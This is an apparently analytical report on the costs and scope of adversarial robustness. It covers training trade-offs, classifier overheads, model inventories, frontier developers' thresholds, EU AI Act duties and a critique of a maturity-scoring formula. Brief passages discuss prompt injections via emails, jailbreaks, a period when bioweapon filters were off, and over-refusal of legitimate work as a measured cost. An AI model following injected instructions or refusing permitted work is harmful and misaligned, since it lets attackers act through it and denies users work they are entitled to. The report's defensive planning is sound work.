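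The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, the same change in $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Whether more data and larger models help

Critics of Tsipras and colleagues doubt that real data resembles their artificial task. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes work suggesting that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* constructs a different task, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy because it needs more examples to find that classifier. More data would help there, but not in Tsipras and colleagues' task,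 where the conflict remains even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly.

Larger networks seem to improve both clean and robust accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues went from a 50-layer network to a 152-layer one, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 60.2% to 64.4% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 36.0%, though training took 2.4 times as long. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10. The larger of its two networks was 94.2% accurate without an attack and 48.3% under attack at 8/255, compared with 92.1% and 43.5% for the smaller. But ordinary networks also improve with size, so these gains don't prove that the gap between robust and ordinary networks is closing.

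The evidence on whether more or better training data helps is mixed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used more computing power and better computer-generated training images to raise the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack to 73.71%. They expect further gains to level off below 100%, partly because some attacks alter a photograph so much that people can't recognise it either. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes cases where extra data widens the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when they had few examples, and reduced it when they had many.

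Collecting more ordinary data is no substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates that attack success falls by about 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, even the better group of models would need about 263 trillion examples to reduce attack success to zero.

A developer can find out which case applies by training both versions of the model on half the data and then on all of it. If the gap in clean accuracy shrinks, more data is probably worth buying.

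### Refusals, computation and delay in language models

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that adversarial training doesn't slow down an image classifier once it is in use, because the finished network is the same size. Language models that use separate classifiers for screening do need extra computation to run those classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 real conversations, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. That figure depends on efficient engineering, such as reusing earlier calculations when a prompt repeats, so a less careful firm would need more computation.

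Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version of the successor system refused 0.05% of real queries and that its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the new ones add about 0.8%.

At a million requests a month, the two refusal rates would mean about 3,800 and 500 refusals. The comparison is rough, because one rate counts extra refusals per conversation and the other counts all refusals per query. Some refused requests may also be real attacks, so a firm should have people read a sample of them before counting them as mistakes. The firm also needs a large enough sample of traffic, since at a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 queries would contain only two or three refusals. An average can also hide the fact that a few users are refused much more often than others. A chemistry teacher, for example, is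 more likely to trigger a chemical-weapons classifier than someone asking for recipes.

The saving in computation comes largely from running the larger classifier only on exchanges that a very small one flags as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues built the larger classifier from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If the small classifier uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model, the larger one uses 20% as much, and 3% of exchanges go to the larger one, the average overhead is 0.1% + 3% × 20% = 0.7%.

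The developer should measure delay separately from computation. A classifier that checks an answer while the main model is writing it may add computation without making the user wait, but one that has to approve a question first adds its whole running time to the wait. The developer should time both the first word and the end of the answer, with the classifiers on and off. It should also report the slowest 5% of answers separately, because a second-stage classifier delays only the conversations it examines.

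For agents, a developer should also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Some of these tasks should ask the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as "do what my manager asks in this email", because an agent that has learnt to ignore instructions in emails might refuse or complete only part of the task. The developer should also test general ability before and after adversarial training, keeping everything else unchanged.

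### Upkeep

In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial training periodically with newly discovered attacks. They consider this relatively easy to add when a firm is retraining its model anyway. A firm that rarely retrains would have to pay for the whole training run. Firms would also have to follow a quickly growing literature. The white paper's searches found 3,848 papers on adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity from 2022 and 5,415 from 2023.

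In addition to training, Jiang and colleagues want organisations to log prompt injections, monitor attack success rates, escalate incidents and manage patches while a model is in use. Each new version of the model also needs its own tests, since the previous version's results may no longer apply.

The scarcest skills are probably spotting that a sudden jump to 86.7% is suspicious and designing an attack for a particular defence. Training code is easier to come by, since Wong and colleagues added their speed-ups in a few lines and many research teams publish their programs. A firm can measure the staff time robustness takes by recording the days engineers and testers spend on it, including days spent on failed training runs.

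### A cost sheet for one model

A hypothetical online marketplace has a model that sorts product photographs into ten categories and flags prohibited goods. Some sellers alter their photographs to evade it. The firm plans to use TRADES with $\beta = 1$ and a 10-step attack limited to about 8/255, and assumes that its photographs are as hard to classify as CIFAR-10 images.

Its other assumptions are:

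- One ordinary training run takes 100 hours on one graphics processor, at $3 an hour.
- Engineers and testers cost $800 a day.
- The model sorts 10,000 photographs a day. Moderators find and correct every ordinary error, which takes one minute each at $20 an hour.
- The firm updates the model twice in the first year, and would have retrained it then anyway.

| Cost in the first year | Calculation | Basis | Amount |
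|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 runs × 11 × 100 hours, less 100 hours for one ordinary run | $k+1$ rule; three runs, as in Pan and Yao; hours and price assumed | $9,600 |
| Engineering | 15 days | Assumed | $12,000 |
| Adaptive testing | 20 days | Assumed | $16,000 |
| Lost clean accuracy | From 95.29% to 88.64%, or 665 more errors a day | Accuracies from Zhang and colleagues; volume and labour assumed | $80,900 |
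| Computation per photograph | Same network, so no change | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | $0 |
| Refusals | None, because the model classifies every photograph | Design of the model | $0 |
| Upkeep | 2 updates, each with the same extra compute, 5 days of engineering and 10 of testing | Compute as above; days assumed | $43,200 |
| **Total** | | | **$161,700** |

The firm raises accuracy under the attack from about zero to 49% for this money. Half the cost comes from ordinary mistakes, which would not appear on any invoice for the robustness project.

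Single-step training would save about $24,300 in compute over the year. But each point of clean accuracy is worth about $12,200, so the saving would disappear if single-step training lost two more points than multi-step training. This could realistically happen, since the single-step method FGSM-RS-CS was 1.8 points less accurate than multi-step training on ordinary photographs in Pan and Yao's tests.

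A more cautious firm could set $\beta$ to 6. In Zhang and colleagues' results, that raises robust accuracy to 56.6% and lowers clean accuracy to 84.92%. The change would cost the marketplace another $45,300 a year, or roughly $6,100 for each extra point of robust accuracy.

The balance would be very different for a large model. If one ordinary training run took 100,000 hours instead of 100, the extra compute for the first version and two updates would cost $28.8 million, so the firm could afford to spend a great deal on making a cheaper training method work.

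## Deciding which models to cover

Breier and colleagues' top grade requires a firm to train "all models" against attacks. A firm that has hardened 20 models can claim to meet this requirement if it thinks those are all it has. If it has another 30 that nobody recorded, it has hardened only 40% of its models, and an assessor who accepts the firm's count will not find out. The assessor should therefore ask for an inventory before asking about training.

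### Making the inventory

Companies often start using AI without their security team's knowledge. The Cloud Security Alliance describes firms that approved trials of AI agents before security staff saw the purchase request, and a marketing employee who set up an agent platform over a weekend. The alliance expects a mature firm to keep registers of its approved models, providers and deployments, and to run tools that search for AI services and for AI components inside other software.

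A less mature firm can compare its existing records by hand. The alliance gives manual reconciliation of three sources as an example of a level 2 practice. Purchase records, cloud bills and code repositories would be sensible choices, since each can reveal models that the other two miss. None will show a chatbot that an employee uses through a personal account, so asking staff would also help.

The alliance's three deployment types give a first idea of what the firm can do about each model it finds:

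| Model | Deployment type | What the firm can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Self-hosted | Retrain, screen and test it |
| Fine-tuned copy of a published model | Self-hosted | Retrain, screen and test each copy |
| Reached through a cloud platform | PaaS (platform as a service) | Screen and test it, and sometimes fine-tune it |
| Reached through the provider's own interface | API/SaaS | Screen and test it |
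| Part of purchased online software | API/SaaS | Limit what it can reach, and test it if the contract allows |

A firm may run a model that it cannot retrain, as when it installs purchased software on its own servers but the vendor has locked the model it contains. The inventory should therefore record separately who runs each model and who can change it.

Fine-tuned copies are easy to undercount. If a team fine-tunes one model separately for five countries, it has five models with different parameters, and a test of one does not cover the others. Five identical copies on five servers count as one model. But a single language model may write slogans in one product and pay invoices in another, so the inventory needs a line for each use. Each line should give the model's name and version, the owner, the base model, the sources of input, the tools the model can use, the systems that receive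 its output, its defences and the date of its last test.

### Finding the security-critical models

The rubric leaves each firm to decide which of its models are security-critical. One way to decide is to assume that an attacker has complete control of the model's output, and then answer four questions about each line of the inventory:

1. **What can the model reach?** List the accounts, tools and private data it can use.
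2. **What would its failure cost?** Estimate the most harm that wrong outputs could do before someone stopped them.
3. **Who can send it inputs?** Include people who can do so indirectly, by writing an email or web page that the model will read or by adding to its training data.
4. **What depends on its output?** Follow the output from system to system until it reaches a person who really checks it.

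Without the assumption of complete control, a team may rate its model as harmless because it is well defended. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind similarly first assesses what a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, and later assesses the risk that remains with them.

Someone outside the model's team should set a limit on acceptable harm in advance. A model is then security-critical if its failure could cost more than the limit and anyone outside a small trusted group can influence its inputs. Here is how a hypothetical insurer with a limit of $50,000 might classify five models:

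| Model | Can reach | Who can send inputs | What depends on the output | Worst cost | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-photo classifier | Nothing | Any customer | Automatic payment of claims up to $2,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Email assistant | Customer files, outgoing mail | Anyone | Staff rely on its summaries | $2 million | Yes |
| Complaint sorter | Nothing | Anyone | A refund agent acts on its labels | $150,000 | Yes |
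| Staffing forecast | Nothing | Internal systems | A manager reads it | $5,000 | No |
| Slogan writer | Nothing | Marketing staff | An editor reads it | $1,000 | No |

The figure for the photo classifier is based on 200 false claims of $2,000 each before a monthly audit catches them. The complaint sorter only attaches labels, but the label "refund agreed" makes another program send money, and 300 refunds of $500 come to $150,000. Anyone who stopped after the first question would miss this and think the sorter harmless.

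If nobody knows the answer to a question about a model, it is safer to treat the model as critical until someone finds out. Anthropic did something like this when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons, so it applied stronger protections as a precaution.

A firm also needs a rule for when to repeat the classification. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. An ordinary firm needs more triggers, because a model can become critical without changing. For example, if the insurer connects its staffing forecast to a program that books and pays temporary workers, the last column of the table may be out of date the same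 day.

### Whether to cover every model

One argument for covering every model is that an input that fools one model may also fool another. Some injections developed against Gemini 2.0, for example, also worked on Gemini 2.5. On this view, attackers can use any unprotected model to develop attacks on protected ones.

But attackers rarely need the firm's minor models for practice. They can download a public model or train their own, so hardening the staffing forecast wouldn't hinder them. The case for hardening is stronger for a close relative of a critical model, such as another fine-tuned copy of the same base, because attackers can't easily get one elsewhere. Even then, adversarial training may be the wrong remedy, since it could make the relative more like the hardened critical model and so more useful for practice. It seems better to limit how much the relative can be queried, and to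 test the critical model against attacks developed on the relative as well.

Where programs act on each other's outputs, an attacker can also reach a major model through a minor one, such as the insurer's complaint sorter. Asking the fourth question identifies such minor models and costs much less than training every model, but it works only if the inventory records the connections correctly. A firm whose agents can call other agents freely may be unable to list those connections, so it has a stronger reason to cover every model or, more simply, to restrict the agents.

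The best argument for covering every model is that firms misjudge which ones are critical. Even specialists change their minds quickly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company at first thought that its GPT-6 Astra model might reach its highest level of concern about cyberattacks, and by 1 September 2026, after more tests, it had concluded that the model did. An insurer without such specialists will presumably make more mistakes.

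A firm can catch some of them with less work by having someone from another team answer the four questions again for a random sample of the models marked "not critical". Suppose there are 40 such models and 4 are wrongly marked. A sample of 8 has a 61% chance of including at least one of the 4, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the firm should review the rest. This won't help if both teams misunderstand the same thing, for example if neither knows that customers can edit a field the model reads.

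The first reason to cover only some models is cost. In the previous section's example, protecting one model for a year cost $161,700, half of it from extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If no attacker has a motive to fool the model, the firm gets nothing in return for those mistakes. Safeguards other than adversarial training can also interfere with ordinary use. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

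Computation is a further expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for its customers, at significant compute cost. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, so the figure is only a rough guide to what defences against attackers would cost. OpenAI is paying for complete coverage of one very capable model, but paying 20% more to run a model that writes slogans may not be worthwhile.

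These drawbacks may shrink as methods improve. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. If protection no longer made models worse at ordinary tasks, the main objection to covering minor models would be the expense of training and testing them.

Skilled testers are scarce too, but software can now do part of their work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The comparison covered classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and Anthropic has a large research staff, so other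 firms shouldn't expect the same result soon. Still, a firm could run automated attacks on its minor models while its specialists work on the critical ones.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises against aiming for the top level everywhere. It suggests that many enterprises aim for levels 3 to 4 in most areas and levels 4 to 5 only in the most important ones, and that smaller firms start with levels 2 to 3. Moving from level 4 to level 5 often takes much more effort, and for many uses the reduction in risk doesn't justify it. This advice is based on experience rather than measurements, and it was written for areas of a security programme, not individual models. But the reasoning applies fairly well to models too, because the last few a firm hardens will usually be those that attackers care about least.

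Selective training seems right for most firms, provided that the inventory and the four questions cover every model. A firm can then run cheap automated attacks on every model it can test, and reserve adversarial training and expert testers for the critical ones. It would stay at "partially implemented" on the Breier rubric but be better protected than a firm that trained every model against one weak attack.

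### How frontier developers choose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reserve their strongest safeguards against misuse for models above a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could help someone do severe harm. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Developer | Threshold | Safeguards against misuse |
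|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Screening classifiers, vetted exemptions, red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, with a further "Critical" level | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring of accounts and, for Astra, restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities |
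| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, or a lower "tracked" level for weapons | Measures chosen for each model, until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) commits the company to protecting models above the weapons threshold with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic expects its safeguards at this threshold to be hard to get around but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. At a further threshold, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, the company plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use.

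Other thresholds trigger different commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that for models capable of high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic promises to publish details of the models' capabilities and of its own monitoring. A reader who sees that a model has "crossed a threshold" therefore needs to know which one before assuming that the model has classifiers.

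Anthropic's less capable models get less protection. The company's February 2026 risk report lists separate measures for models at AI Safety Levels 2 and 3, with real-time classifiers on the level 3 list. When Anthropic first activated level 3 in May 2025, it reserved the right to turn off the level 3 measures for any model that proved not to need them.

OpenAI's thresholds work in a similar way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2025 version, says that High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks triggers misuse safeguards when OpenAI releases a model to outsiders. High capability in improving AI triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability, but had to do so later because of Astra. In tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI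 also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, so the thresholds may change.

Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. If a model does reach a level, the company also considers what other public models can do. If a rival model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. That reasoning makes sense for information that is available elsewhere, but not for the insurer's refund agent, because an attacker can't get the insurer's money from anyone else's model.

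Capability thresholds are therefore a poor test of whether an ordinary firm's model is security-critical. They measure what a person could do with the model's help, whereas the four questions cover what happens when someone fools the model. A road-sign classifier offers no help with weapons and would fall below every threshold in the table, yet misreading a stop sign can kill someone. Other firms can usefully copy the practice of setting the threshold first and assessing the model without its defences.

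Firms that build on another company's model should also check whether that company has a safety framework. In late 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Defences that several models share

A firm with many models may be able to harden one base model and fine-tune the others from it, instead of repeating the expensive training for each one. But ordinary fine-tuning rewards right answers on unaltered inputs and does nothing to preserve robustness, so the firm has to test each fine-tuned model. If the base model is public, attackers can also study it for as long as they like.

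A shared classifier can screen the inputs and outputs of several models, including some the firm can't retrain. For example, the insurer could send all its requests to outside language models through one gateway and run the classifier there. This doesn't work for a model inside purchased online software, because the requests never pass through the insurer's gateway.

Input purification is meant to remove the attack before the input reaches the model. For an image, a program can add random noise to drown out the attacker's small changes, then use an image-generating model to remove the noise. For an email, it can delete invisible text or rewrite the message in plain words. Purification needs no change to the main model, but it may remove details that the model needs, and it does little about a sticker that covers half a sign. An attacker who knows about the purifier can look for changes that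 it doesn't remove. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke include one that deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image.

With all three methods, one failure can expose every model behind the defence. For classifiers, Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject.

Whether this makes a shared defence worse depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a firm has 20 models, and each defence has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If each model has its own defence and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, but the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero. With one shared defence, the chance of a failure is 5%, but a failure exposes all 20 models. On average, one model is exposed per year in both cases.

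Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will give them, so the shared defence is much safer against that person. The insurer might prefer separate defences, because it could recover from one bad month of false claims but not from the failure of every system at once. But separate defences built by the same team with the same code would often fail together. A team that maintains only one defence can also put more work into it, which may lower the 5%.

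A shared defence can also fail because some requests never reach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it lasted eleven months, which works out to about 400,000 chats a day. Because the filters weren't running, nobody would have needed a jailbreak, and the classifiers' test results did not apply to those chats.

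The inventory can help prevent this if it lists every route by which requests reach a model, including routes for staff, contractors and testers. The firm can then test each route daily by sending a harmless request that the classifier should block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

Further layers that don't depend on the first also help. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has four: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines answers in more detail, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks. The slower monitoring can use more computation per answer because no user is waiting for the result, but it may discover a dangerous answer only after someone has read it.

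### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against attacks for only some systems and models. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. They also include systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as education and employment. This second group includes systems that decide university admissions or judge creditworthiness.

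Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models whose failures or misuse could do harm across the EU market. The same firm can have duties under both articles, or under neither:

| What the firm provides | Main duty concerning attacks |
|---|---|
| A high-risk system | Article 15: an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance |
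| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55: evaluation with adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity |
| A narrow model, such as a staffing forecast, in a system that is not high-risk | None under these two articles |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to the whole system, while most research on robustness concerns models. A provider can reasonably count access limits, human checks and adversarial training towards compliance. It can't assume that a hardened model makes the system compliant, because an attacker may attack another component. If a bank builds a high-risk credit system on another company's language model, the bank has to meet Article 15 for the system, even if the model's developer has met Article 55.

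Neither article sets a minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows the EU's approved standards will be presumed to comply. The European Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but Nolte and colleagues expected them to take a few years.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards against systemic risks to withstand adversarial attacks and suit how the developer distributes the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages, though a developer that publishes a model's parameters could hardly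 rely on monitoring inputs.

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward one passport number would probably not count as one of these risks, although it may break other laws.

Like the developers' own frameworks, the Code is selective. A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had the full assessment. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk, do more than slightly better on relevant benchmarks, or have any known technical difference that would make it more dangerous. The developer then need not publish a summary of its report on the model or update the report every six months. If the older model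 loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act originally applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so providers should check the date in the current text of the law.

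## Scoring an organisation and pricing the next grade

Breier and colleagues combine the grades of all an organisation's controls into a score for how well they protect its assets, and add a cost formula for deciding how far to implement each control. In their worked example, the best implementation score for a control that could be robust model training is 0.7, so a firm would deliberately stop short of "fully implemented". That result follows from the cost curve they assumed and the ratio they chose to minimise, so it is not evidence about robust training itself.

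### From grades to a score

The method needs four kinds of number:

- **Base weights**, from 0 to 5, for how much a control contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each control has one set for preventing incidents (proactive) and another for dealing with them (reactive), so it has six base weights. They stay the same in every assessment.
- **Asset values**, from 1 to 100, for how much each asset matters to the organisation.
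- **Mappings**, from 0 to 5, for how much each control does for each asset.
- **Implementation scores**, from 0 to 1, for how fully each control is in place.

The assessor first works out each control's share of the protection of each asset, which is its relative weight. For one asset and one of the six combinations, such as proactive integrity, the formula is:

$$W_{ij}=\frac{B_i\,M_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}B_k\,M_{kj}}$$

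Here $B_i$ is the base weight of control $i$, $M_{ij}$ is its mapping to asset $j$, and $n$ is the number of controls. The denominator sums the product $B_i M_{ij}$ over all controls, so the weights for an asset sum to 1. If every product is 0, all the weights are 0.

The other four formulas turn these weights into scores:

$$P_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}S_i\qquad F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\qquad C_j=P_jV_j\qquad TC=\sum_{j=1}^{m}C_j$$

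- $S_i$ is the implementation score of control $i$.
- $P_j$ is the protection score of asset $j$.
- $F$ is the final score, the plain average over all $m$ assets.
- $V_j$ is the asset's value as a share of the value of all assets.
- $C_j$ is the asset's security coverage, its protection score times its value.
- $TC$ is total coverage, which is the average protection score weighted by value.

The paper's example has three controls and four assets. Breier and colleagues suggest that the controls could be load balancing, data storage and robust model training:

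| | Load balancing | Data storage | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive base weights (C, I, A) | 0, 0, 4 | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Reactive base weights (C, I, A) | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Mapping to A1 (value 45) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mapping to A2 (value 10) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mapping to A3 (value 35) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mapping to A4 (value 75) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of full implementation | 15,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |

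Suppose the implementation scores are 0.8 for load balancing, 0.7 for data storage and 0.5 for robust training. For the proactive integrity of A1, load balancing contributes nothing, data storage contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and robust training 4 × 5 = 20. The relative weights are 6/26 ≈ 0.23 and 20/26 ≈ 0.77, so the protection score is 0.23 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55. The other three assets score 0.70, 0.59 and 0.70. The plain average and the average weighted by value are both 0.63, but they would differ if the most valuable asset were the worst protected.

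Repeating this for all six combinations and adding up the total coverages gives one figure for the organisation. Each control can add this much to it:

| Control | Coverage at full implementation | Share of attainable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 1.738 | 29% |
| Data storage | 3.025 | 51% |
| Robust training | 1.177 | 20% |
| All three | 5.939 | 100% |

The maximum is 5.939 instead of 6 because no control provides reactive availability for A2. The paper's table of relative weights lists data storage as providing it, although storage has a base weight of 0 for that property. For the reactive confidentiality of A3, the table gives storage 0.57 and robust training 0.43, but the formula gives 0.67 and 0.33. Correcting these two entries doesn't change the paper's recommended scores.

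### How much depends on the inputs

Robust training accounts for only 20% of the coverage because its mapping to A4, the most valuable asset, is 0. If an assessor raised that mapping to 1, the lowest value above zero, robust training's share would increase to 35%.

Implementation scores are uncertain too. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had two assessors score the same 15 controls on two open-source AI projects, using the same files as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, they agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were at most one level apart in 97%. In the Breier example, a disagreement of one grade, or 0.5, changes total coverage by 10 percentage points for robust training and 25 for data storage. Breier and colleagues recommend varying the scores before the assessment to find which controls the assessor has to grade most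 precisely. Data storage is the most sensitive control in this example.

The top of the scale is also misleading. Because the relative weights always sum to 1, an asset gets a perfect score once the organisation has fully implemented every control on its list, however weak those controls are. For the proactive availability of A2, the only control is data storage, which has a base weight of 1 out of 5 and a mapping of 2 out of 5, but fully implementing it still gives A2 a protection score of 1.

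For the same reason, an organisation can raise its score by dropping a control from the list. Take a firm that scores 0.8 for load balancing, 0.7 for data storage and 0 for robust training. Its coverage is 59% of the attainable total. If it persuades the assessor to drop robust training as not applicable, that control's weight passes to data storage and coverage rises to 73%. Raising robust training to 0.7 would have given the same result. An assessor who agrees to drop a control should therefore report the score with and without it.

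### The cost curve and the recommended scores

Breier and colleagues calculate the cost of a control from its implementation score $S$ and the cost of full implementation $Y_{max}$:

$$Y=\big((2S-1)^3+1\big)\times\frac{Y_{max}}{2}$$

For robust training, with a maximum of 12,000 units, this gives:

| Implementation score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 2,928 | 5,250 | 6,000 | 6,750 | 9,072 | 12,000 |

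They reason that costs rise quickly when an organisation starts on a control, level off in the middle and rise quickly again near perfection. This is plausible for some controls, but they chose the curve's shape to match that reasoning rather than deriving it from spending data.

The scores are chosen to minimise the ratio of total cost to total coverage, with every control at 0.1 or more. The resulting scores are 0.8 for load balancing and 0.7 for each of the other controls. They cost about 31,500 of a possible 57,000 units and provide about 73% of the attainable coverage.

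The same curve gives a price for moving from "partially implemented" to "fully implemented". If the middle grade again stands for 0.5, the whole step costs 6,000 units for robust training, but the two halves of it are very different:

| Step | Cost | Gain in coverage | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 750 | 5.0 points | 151 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5,250 | 5.0 points | 1,060 |

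The curve's price for the first half, from 0.5 to 0.75, is hard to believe. The curve is flat at 0.5, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 would cost only 48 units. A firm with 20 models might have spent 6,000 units on hardening the 4 critical ones, or 1,500 each. Extending the same training to the other 16 could reasonably earn it a 0.75, but at the same price per model that would cost 24,000 units, 32 times what the curve predicts. Shared code and experience would make the later models cheaper, but probably not by that much.

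The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which grades contractors' security, gives slightly less credit for covering only the critical cases. According to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor loses all 5 points for multi-factor authentication if nobody uses it, and 3 if only remote and privileged users do. Covering only these critical users therefore earns 2 of the 5 points, or 0.4. CMMC gives partial credit for only two requirements and treats the rest as met or not met. If "partially implemented" were worth 0.4 in the Breier example, the step to full implementation would cost about the same, 6,048 units, but would add 12 points of coverage instead of 10.

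### Why the ratio is lowest at 0.75

For a single control, some algebra shows where the recommended scores come from. Multiplying out the cost formula gives:

$$Y=Y_{max}\,(4S^3-6S^2+3S)$$

The control's coverage is $wS$, where $w$ is what it adds at full implementation. The ratio of cost to coverage is then:

$$\frac{Y}{wS}=\frac{Y_{max}}{w}\,(4S^2-6S+3)=\frac{Y_{max}}{w}\Big(4\,(S-0.75)^2+0.75\Big)$$

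The squared term can't be negative, so the ratio is lowest when that term is zero, at $S=0.75$. The cost and usefulness of the control don't affect this, so the result is the same for backups, door locks and robust training.

When several controls share one ratio, those with more coverage per unit of cost score slightly above 0.75 and the others slightly below. In the example, the exact scores are 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74. Breier and colleagues' scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 are the best available in steps of 0.1.

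The minimum of 0.1 matters because, without it, the lowest ratio of cost to coverage comes from setting load balancing to 0.75 and both robust training and secure data storage to zero. The firm would spend 8,438 units, about 6,500 per unit of coverage instead of about 7,300, but would reach only 22% of the attainable coverage. An organisation that looks only at the ratio will buy the cheapest protection and stop there, whether or not that is enough.

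### Other curves and other aims

The recommended scores change completely with the cost curve. This table keeps the same controls, the same ratio and the minimum of 0.1, with scores in the order load balancing, data storage, robust training:

| Assumed cost | Best score for a single control | Best scores for the three controls | Coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues' curve | 0.75 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 73% |
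| Proportional to the score | All scores equally good | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 36% |
| 40% of the maximum to start, the rest proportional to the score | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
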